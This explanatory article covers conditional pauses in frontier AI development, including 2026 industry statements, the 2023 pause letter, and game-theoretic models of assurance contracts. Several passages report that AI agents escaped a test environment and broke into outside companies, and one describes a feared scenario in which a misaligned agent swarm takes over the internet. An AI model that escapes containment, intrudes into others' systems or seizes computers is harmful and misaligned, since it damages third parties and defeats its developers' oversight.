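# Conditional pauses in frontier AI: commitments to stop if rivals stop or draw close

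## What is a conditional pause, and why would anyone offer one?

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, said it expected to slow or temporarily pause its most advanced work if other developers "at or near the frontier" also slowed or stopped and Anthropic could verify that they had. The statement comes near the end of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. This kind of commitment is called a conditional pause. A company or state undertakes to stop or slow frontier AI development once a stated condition holds, and until then it carries on as before.

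According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, no frontier developer had previously called explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Within two months, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development.

### The frontier, pausing and pacing

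The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached. A frontier developer is a company or state project whose best models are at or near it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the two leading labs, and Google competes with both. Chinese developers trail them, and many release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios reported in the summer that such models were closing the gap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

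A pause is a temporary stop to developing AI models beyond a set level of capability or scale. Existing products stay on the market, and work on models below that level continues. Pacing means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it, and most company leaders who spoke up in autumn 2026 wanted pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", five months after his company had said it would expect to pause under the right conditions. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes careful developers can build it safely, but wants them to slow down. Anthropic has since added a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026), and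 Amodei said the delay could grow.

An observer can check compliance with a pause by finding out whether anybody trained a model above the limit. Checking a pace requires judging whether progress is too fast, and developers can argue about that for a long time. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described an even looser standard on X, in which pacing has no fixed delay and labs give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars.

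Some researchers think pacing is not enough. Lifland wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and governments to negotiate an international slowdown during the pause. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

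### Why stopping alone may achieve little

Anthropic argued that if only one lab stopped, the front-runner would change, but the wider deliberation that a slowdown is meant to allow would not begin. If the least cautious developers used the time to catch up, everyone could end up less safe. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, connects this with what Amanda Askell and her co-authors had earlier called a collective action problem, in which all the developers would be better off cooperating but each believes it would gain by defecting. He adds that each lab may think itself more careful than its rivals, which would let it keep going with a clear conscience.

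Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses alone. If nothing slows the rival, it catches up after four months and then moves ahead, so the pause gains the world at most four months, however long the leader waits. If the second-place developer pauses alone instead, the world gains no time, because the leader would have reached the next level first anyway.

The assumption that nothing slows the rival may be wrong. Amodei concedes that a company at the front "accelerates the field", so a leader that stopped might also slow its followers somewhat. Another reason to move early, according to Lifland, is that a US pause would show China that the United States is serious, making a deal more likely.

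Developers sometimes pause alone. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. In August OpenAI paused some model work again because it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety policy. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued to Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without that pause, so pausing can help a developer as well as set it back. But both pauses were partial, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped developing frontier models. A 14-day wait is shorter than almost any lead, and the argument against pausing alone applies when the pause has to last longer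 than the lead.

### The 2023 open letter

The best-known call for a pause offered developers no such assurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The letter eventually received 31,810 signatures.

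The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, explained the scope of the pause nine days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other AI research and the use of systems already on sale would continue. The limit could be a ceiling on compute, the computing power used to train a model. The institute answered the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, in effect claiming that the leaders were more than six months ahead. It also suspected that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and thought a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

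No lab paused because, according to Felstead, none could be confident that the others would follow. The letter included no method for checking a halt and no commitment that would bind a lab only if its rivals signed too. Most of the people who signed it had no frontier training run to stop.

The organizers had not expected success either. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Albergotti's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023) that he never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to discuss one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, told an audience in Paris, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). By Tegmark's measure, the letter did well. Six months later, work was "still charging ahead", according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), but voters were telling pollsters about their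 fears and governments were hurrying to write rules. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, thought the letter's authors had lost credibility with the people they needed to persuade.

So the episode is good evidence that urging labs to pause does not stop a race. It reveals little about how labs would respond to a conditional proposal, because nobody made one. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, came close to asking for one that September. In the institute's *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023), he complained that the companies acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" a slowdown might happen.

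### What an offer is worth

A conditional offer gives part of the answer Aguirre wanted. A developer that would welcome a slowdown, but fears falling behind if it slows down alone, can say publicly that it will slow down if its rivals do. Anthropic wants the option to slow down so that alignment research and public institutions have time to keep up. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company concedes that this overstates the real gain in productivity. If the trend continues, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor.

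Not everyone accepts that premise. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) comes from academics who have published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Readers who agree have less reason to want any kind of pause.

A company that offers to pause if others do also gets credit for caution straight away, while giving up nothing until the others act. Anthropic's offer was worded as a forecast ("we expect that we would") and depended on verification, meaning agreed methods for checking that members are doing what they promised. The systems for this do not yet exist, so even a sincere offer might never lead to a pause.

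### Participation, parity and risk

"We would pause if" can end in several ways, and people who discuss pauses often run them together.

Anthropic's June statement ends with a participation condition, which is that other developers join in. A formal version needs a participation threshold, which is the number or share of parties that must join before anyone has to stop. The threshold is meant to remove the fear of stopping alone. An assurance contract works the same way, binding its signers only if enough others sign.

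A capability-parity trigger is met when the capabilities of a rival's AI come within a set margin of the leader's, regardless of what the rival has promised.

Under a risk condition, developers stop because a model has proved dangerous. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme of this kind, which Felstead calls the most developed pause proposal. Evaluators test whether a frontier model has certain dangerous capabilities. If it does, its developer stops working on it, and the other developers are told the result and stop work on anything similar. Someone then studies the danger and looks for a way to reduce it, and work resumes only when the model meets the scheme's safety thresholds. In the debate after the 2023 letter, "conditional pause" sometimes meant only this kind. Its supporters like it because nobody has to stop work before there is evidence of danger, and because a later pause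 leaves safety researchers with more powerful models to study. However, the scheme depends on tests that catch the danger in time.

Each condition requires a developer to know different things. To apply a participation condition, it must know what its rivals are doing, and to apply a parity condition, it must know what they have built. For a risk condition, it can begin by testing its own model. One company can hold more than one of these conditions. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a risk condition that didn't require rivals to stop too. Alaga and Schuett's scheme combines risk and participation conditions. A dangerous test result starts the pause, which spreads as other developers take part.

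Parity causes the most confusion, because a rival drawing close can either trigger a developer's restraint or end it. Under an assist clause, such as the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, a developer promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to the goal and to help it instead. A lead clause commits a developer to restraint only while it is clearly ahead, so the commitment lapses when a rival gets close. Lifland applies a version of this to states. If negotiations with China fail, he says, the United States should go on "as slowly as possible without losing to China", which means speeding up as China gets closer.

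Suppose one developer has an assist clause, its closest competitor has a lead clause, and the gap between them shrinks to a month. The first must then stop work, while the second may speed up. The clauses make different assumptions about the rival, since helping it makes sense if it is careful and racing it makes sense if it is reckless. If Felstead is right that labs tend to think they are the careful ones, a developer judging its own competitor will seldom conclude that it should help.

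### The parts of a conditional pause

Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Felstead lists commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection among the features that might make a pause effective. The 2023 letter and the 2026 statement both leave several of these seven parts unspecified.

| Part | What it settles | Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
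|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Who has to stop | All AI labs | Well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries |
| Trigger | What starts the pause | None: labs should stop at once | Others verifiably slow or stop; what prompts the first move is open |
| Observer | Who finds out the facts | Nobody named | Developers, using systems that do not yet exist |
| Adjudicator | Who rules on disputed facts | Nobody named | An open question |
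| Obligations | What members must not do | Train systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Slow down or pause; no level given |
| Response to a breach | What happens if a member cheats | None; governments step in if labs fail to start | None given |
| End | When work may resume | After at least six months | An open question |

A developer that pauses alone on a risk condition can control every step itself, and OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows the difficulty with that. The company tested Astra, judged the result against its own policy and would decide when to resume. Axios reported that, in the same week, OpenAI was rewriting the policy that contained the threshold.

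## How does an assurance contract work, and where does it fail?

An assurance contract binds its signers only if enough parties sign. Economists studied these contracts as a way to pay for things like streetlights and flood defenses, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Anthropic's June offer is similar, though Anthropic signed nothing and didn't say how many parties would have to agree.

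Whether a contract could produce a pause depends on why developers keep going. They may be afraid of stopping alone, which a contract can address. But if they also hope to continue while the others stop, somebody has to enforce the contract after everyone has signed.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. For AI developers, defecting means racing. A developer in this position races whether its rival races or pauses, so even a firm promise from the rival to pause doesn't change its decision.

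The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to go for the stag if he expects the other to, and otherwise to settle for a rabbit. Developers in a stag hunt would each pause if they were sure that the others would. Racing and pausing are both equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change course, but everyone prefers the equilibrium in which all pause.

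The two games differ most once a pause has begun. In a stag hunt, members don't want to restart as long as they can see that the others have stopped, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma every member wants to cheat from the first day.

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes US Vice President JD Vance on whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" In a prisoner's dilemma, his answer wouldn't depend on China's choice, because the United States would do better by continuing whether or not China paused.

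### Which game are AI developers playing?

People who think a pause is hopeless usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind for good, which would make any arms-control agreement unstable. Hunter Ash wrote in 2026 that the logic of deterrence fails for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, quotes both and disputes them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already objected to the comparison in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), and they think racing makes rivals more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), call the situation a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build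 it is also extremely dangerous for the racers.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces the dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt to one inequality. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first to arrive gets A and the second gets B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

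Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and the slower country's chance of winning drops from 50 to 30 percent. Accelerating alone then adds 0.2 × 80, or 16, to a country's expected value. If the expected loss from catastrophe is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 20, this is a stag hunt. In both cases a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because its own caution can no longer prevent that loss.

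The LessWrong post uses the probability of doom instead. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. If only one side builds it, that side loses control of its AI with probability q, which dooms both sides, and otherwise wins. Building while the rival pauses is worse than pausing too once q is greater than W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, which is close to Ash's position. If doom is nine times as bad, a 10 percent chance is enough to make the race a stag hunt, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. One reader objected that powerful people may hope superintelligence will save them from aging and death, which could make winning worth much more to them than the post assumes.

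In the post's model, the harm of coming second does not move the crossover, but it does affect how much assurance a side needs before pausing. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. If the chance of doom is 20 percent, pausing is the better choice as long as the rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is worth −3 instead, that threshold rises to 62 percent. With losing at −1 and a 12 percent chance of doom, the game is still a stag hunt, but the rival must be about 81 percent likely to pause.

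The post also compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas a pause is temporary and benefits developers by lowering the risk when they resume. With the first set of numbers, a joint pause beats building alone only if it cuts the chance of doom from 20 percent to below about 11 percent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that may be unequal. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and gives an advantage over a rival that pauses. In the winner-takes-all case with little uncertainty about the technology, two equal states can sustain a joint pause if they think catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Either state would pause while the other raced only if that ratio were at least about 8.9. Between those figures the states are in a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause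 if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Below 1.6, both race.

Now give one state a lead large enough that it would win 88 percent of the time on equal terms, and make catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good. The leader does better to pause even if its rival races. The laggard does better to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38. The leader cannot use its pause as a bargaining chip, since it would pause anyway, and the laggard has nothing to gain by signing. (A paused state can still win in this model, so "pausing" there is closer to slow, careful development than to a full stop.)

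*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who fall behind in a simulated race tend to develop less safely. Its payoffs also show how risk can build up unnoticed. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so unsafe play looks better for both. Over the whole race, two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safe play is therefore better for both once the accumulated risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

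*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to modeling the pacing that company leaders called for in autumn 2026. Two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research. At low risk, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. At high risk, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing can hold without any contract. In the middle range both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other. In one such case, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival draws level. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make the leader race, although both firms would earn more by pacing together. Faster safety research widens the range in which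 pacing can hold, and hidden progress inside the firms narrows it.

This suggests that developers in the same race can be playing different games. According to the LessWrong post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. Anyone who believes that, and thinks extinction is much more than nine times as bad as winning is good, has reason to pause if the others will. A competitor that thinks the risk is negligible would rather race while the others pause. Abraham and colleagues assume that everyone shares one estimate, which simplifies the mathematics but describes the industry poorly.

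### Five developers and a threshold

Suppose there are five equal developers. Each gains 10 from a safer world if at least four of them pause, and a developer that pauses loses 4 in progress and revenue. The table shows one developer's payoff based on how many of the other four pause or sign.

| Others that pause or sign | No contract: pause / continue | All five must sign: sign / refuse | Four must sign: sign / refuse |
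|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −4 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 3 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 |
| 4 | 6 / 10 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 10 |

Without a contract, a developer that pauses with too few others loses 4. Under a contract that binds only if all five developers sign, a developer that signs gains 6 if the rest sign and 0 if they don't, so signing is never worse than refusing. If the participation threshold is four, one developer can free-ride, gaining 10 by staying out while the others pause.

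Every developer would like to be the one that stays out, and the contract doesn't specify which one that will be. If they cannot agree and each leaves its decision to chance, then in one equilibrium each signs with a probability of six in seven. The contract then fails about 15 percent of the time, and each developer's expected payoff is 5.4, compared with 6 when all five sign the stricter contract.

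Requiring all five to sign prevents free riding but gives every developer a veto. If one of them thinks the danger is exaggerated and values the pause at 3 instead of 10, signing would leave it worse off by 1. It would refuse, and the other four would each lose the 6 they would have gained. A threshold of four would let them go ahead without it. A developer whose signature is indispensable can also demand payment for signing. Unanimity can fail even without bad faith. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of signing, there is a 59 percent chance that all five sign and a 92 percent chance that at least four do.

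### A prize for the outsider

The example leaves out developers' greatest fear, that whoever stays out takes the lead. Suppose an outsider gains a prize of 8 when the other four pause, and each of those four loses 7 because of the outsider's lead.

Under the four-signature contract, staying out while the others pause now gives the outsider 18 instead of 10. The four that pause get 10 − 4 − 7, or −1 each, which is worse than if nobody had paused, so no group of four would knowingly sign. If the outsider's lead reduced each one's payoff by less than 6, four might still sign and tolerate a free rider that gained a lot.

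The prize does not affect the decision to sign the five-signature contract. If one developer refuses, nobody pauses and there is no lead to take, so signing still yields 6 and refusing still yields 0. But once all five have stopped, a member that secretly continues can gain the 18 that it could not get by refusing to sign. A high threshold therefore replaces free riding with cheating, which may be harder to detect than a refusal to sign because a developer can hide a training run.

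The size of the prize depends partly on where the outsider starts, since it gains little from a pause shorter than the lead it has to make up. The example also assumes that four pauses are enough to make the world safer. If the outsider can reach the dangerous level by itself, the benefit of 10 disappears too.

### Provision points and refund bonuses

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the theory with a town that must build a dike before a river floods. A resident who helps when the others don't loses 100. One who helps along with the others gets 900, and one who stays at home while they build gets 950. The mayor announces that work will start only if enough people turn up. This removes the risk of losing 100, but residents can still get more by staying at home while others build. The incentive to free ride disappears only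 if the mayor requires everybody to take part before work starts.

There is also a second equilibrium, in which nobody signs. A resident who expects even one neighbor to refuse has nothing to gain by signing, so any drawback, such as a walk to the town hall, is enough to keep them at home. The neighbors reason in the same way. For an AI developer, the drawback might be an unhappy investor. If signing lowers a developer's payoff by 1 in the five-developer example, it is worthwhile only if each of the other four is at least about 64 percent likely to sign.

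Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a version in which people choose how much to give. A collector buys a streetlight if the contributions cover its price, called the provision point, and otherwise returns the money. If the light costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two neighbors, each can give 50. Neither will give 49 to save a little, because that would lose them a light worth 60. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, once they rule out certain implausible strategies, every equilibrium of this game is efficient. The proof requires everyone to know what the light is worth to everyone else. They warn that with less information, people may gamble on giving too little.

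The result also depends on a small cut in one person's contribution causing a large drop in what the group gets, as it can when the group is funding a single light. When the group can have several lights, a single round of contributions no longer guarantees an efficient result, and Bagnoli and Lipman need a more complicated game with repeated rounds. A pause above a stated level resembles the single light, since a developer either trains a model above the level or does not. Pacing comes in degrees, so a developer can go slightly faster than promised and hope the agreement survives. An assurance contract for pacing would therefore need a sharp limit.

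Tabarrok's solution to the nobody-signs problem is a bonus, which a sponsor promises to pay everyone who signs if too few people sign. If the bonus persuades enough people to sign, the sponsor pays nothing. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example in which a signer pays $80 for something worth $100 if the contract succeeds and collects the bonus if it fails. Signing is better than refusing in both cases, provided the contract needs every signature. With a bonus of 1 in the five-signature contract, a developer gets 6 by signing if the others sign, 1 by signing if they don't, and 0 by refusing, so it has a reason to sign even if it expects the others to refuse.

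The bonus does not remove free riders when the threshold is below full membership. Tabarrok shows that in a group of five with a threshold of four, exactly four sign. The bonus also cannot persuade a developer that would be worse off if the contract succeeded and it had to pause. Tabarrok's results weaken when people's valuations of the good are private. In one case, with many people whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the contract that earns the sponsor most succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. Cason and Zubrickas tested contracts with refund bonuses in a 2017 experiment and, according to Cato Unbound, found that the bonuses increased the provision of public goods. That result is encouraging for getting developers to sign, but they could secretly keep training afterward, whereas participants who have paid into such a fund cannot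 secretly take their money back.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

A town can take a resident to court for breaking a contract, but states have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines what states can achieve when an agreement has to enforce itself. Economists who study such agreements test whether any member would gain by leaving and whether any outsider would gain by joining; in a self-enforcing agreement, neither would. Barrett's models indicate that these agreements do little when many countries share the resource they are meant to protect.

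Without the prize, a pause by four of the five developers passes both tests. A member that left would leave only three developers pausing and lose its payoff of 6, and the outsider prefers its 10 to the 6 it would get by joining. A pause by all five fails because any member can leave and get 10 while the other four keep pausing.

A contract that needs all five is supposed to prevent this by ending the pause for everyone if one leaves. But the other four get 6 each by continuing the pause and nothing by ending it, so they have every reason to sign a new contract among themselves. A developer that foresees this can refuse to sign from the start and wait for the others to sign without it. Barrett's second model accounts for this problem by requiring that an agreement hold even when its members can renegotiate.

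The outsider's prize makes the threat to call off the pause more believable. If one developer's lead would leave the four that pause with −1 each, they will not pause without that developer, and it knows this. So the fear of being overtaken, which makes a partial pause hard to arrange, could help a complete one to form. Whether members then keep to it depends on how quickly they detect cheating and how they respond. If the game is repeated, they can respond by racing again, though Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end the game.

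Members can also penalize an outsider, for example by restricting trade. A penalty above 4 makes joining the other four better than free riding on them. With the prize of 8, the penalty must be above 12.

### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

So far every player has known that safety takes four pauses. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know how much is enough. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips and another €20 set aside. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip a student bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but unless the group bought enough chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual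 amounts, but neither was binding.

Twenty groups knew they needed 150 chips, and 18 of them avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one member had bought far fewer chips than promised. The other 20 groups knew only that the danger threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four reduced its probability to between 80 and 93 percent, but still lost. In half of all the groups, the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, but this made no significant difference.

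The students who did not know the threshold pledged nearly 16 chips each, slightly more than those who did, but then bought about half that many. At least 75 percent of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged, while 98 percent of the students who knew the threshold bought at least as many as they had pledged.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. If nine students have bought 15 chips each and the group is known to need 150, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range lowers the probability of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also gets 5 cents back, so a chip that costs €1 is worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole.

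AI developers are more like the second set of groups, since nobody has established at what capability AI becomes catastrophic or how many developers must stop to prevent it. Suppose that in the five-developer example the number of pauses needed is equally likely to be anything from one to five. Each additional pause then raises every developer's expected benefit by 2, but a developer loses 4 by pausing, so it continues, even though its pause would raise the five developers' combined expected benefit by 10. A binding contract that needs all five still leaves each developer 6 better off, because it ties each one's restraint to everybody else's. Because the students had no such contract, their failure is a strong warning about voluntary pledges but a weaker one about binding contracts.

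Reducing uncertainty about the threshold also helps, even if some remains. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, groups tended to succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and the shift between the two was abrupt. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* found that an uncertain threshold leads to more cooperation than no threshold. Better tests for dangerous capabilities might therefore make a pause easier to agree on as well as better aimed. But developers may cooperate less than the students in the 2012 experiment, who could keep only a few euros, and gain no power over the rest of the group, by holding back their contributions.

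### A lost lead cannot be refunded

Bagnoli and Lipman's collector holds the money until the total is known, and so can return every contribution. A contract for a pause can likewise count signatures before anyone stops work, so developers lose nothing if too few sign. Once the pause begins, however, they lose time they could have spent training a more powerful model. If a member turns out in the sixth month to have been training all along, the others cannot recover those months. A fund could compensate them with money, but they would still be behind.

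This undermines the main attraction of the five-signature contract, that signing is never worse than refusing. Suppose all five developers sign, but one cheats and its model brings the danger the pause was meant to prevent. The honest members lose 4 by pausing and 7 to the cheat's lead, and get no safety in return, which leaves them at −11. An honest developer can now expect to gain from signing only if the chance that all four others keep their word is above 65 percent. If the others decide independently, each must have about a 90 percent chance of keeping its word.

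## What have AI company leaders said they would do if rivals paused?

Two statements from 2026 come close to answering this question. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave a three-word answer in January, and Anthropic made a longer offer in June. Since then, the heads of the leading Western developers have mostly talked about slowing down together, what governments should do, and limits that nobody has set yet.

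### Hassabis at Davos and Anthropic in June

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. "I think so," he said. The interviewer had proposed the condition, and it was easy to accept because nobody would be left to take the lead if everyone paused. Still, Hassabis was answering a question about a full stop. At the same meeting, Amodei said he would prefer a slower pace, but that did not commit him to slowing down.

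Anthropic's offer of 4 June came with a requirement that well-funded developers in more than one country "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). If the requirement is part of the offer, Anthropic would not have to stop even if OpenAI and Google both did, until a developer in another country, presumably China, also stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations called this an "extremely complex process of AI arms control".

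### July: a standards body and a letter

On 14 July Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models and, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government supervision. As Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes the plan, developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models from any country would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Independent members would hold most of the board seats.

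This is a risk condition and, unlike Anthropic's offer, it includes a body that decides when the condition holds. But it doesn't commit Google to stopping when OpenAI stops. A test 30 days before release also comes after the developer has trained the model, so it is better at keeping a dangerous model off the market than at preventing its creation. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, both praised the idea.

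Altman's own statements that month were vaguer. According to Axios, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace" development so that society has time to harden its defenses. He did not say in either remark what OpenAI would do if a rival slowed down.

He also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later because, they wrote, the world lacks the tools to do so and every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei signed, as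 did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

Some signers went further in their comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

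Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed. Zhao commented that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. All the comments on the letter are personal, so they show what some of Meta's senior researchers think but not what Meta would do. None of the first 20 signers listed works for a Chinese developer. Fudan University, in Shanghai, published an analysis of Anthropic's June proposal that noted its "strict limitations", but academics cannot make promises for Chinese companies. Without a promise from those companies, the international part of Anthropic's requirement has no Chinese counterpart.

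### September: Amodei's first essay and the replies

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower growth in capability but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together as a devoted group. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak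 models of the time, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed immediately and unilaterally to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. The third was coordination with authoritarian states. Anthropic thus made the steps that would slow it down depend on its rivals and on governments.

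According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought the easiest deal between states would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

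Altman called the evaluators a "great idea", promised that OpenAI would have them too, and said the company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, agreed that development needed to slow down. According to Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Hassabis and Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and Washington dismissed the idea as a hoax. Altman's promise is the most specific of these replies. It is also a small example of one developer matching another within days, though the step doesn't require either to train more slowly.

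Agreeing on an actual slowdown was harder. Altman went over three pacing proposals the industry had discussed with OpenAI's staff. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant. He supports pacing, but thinks it is much easier to endorse the idea than any particular way of doing it.

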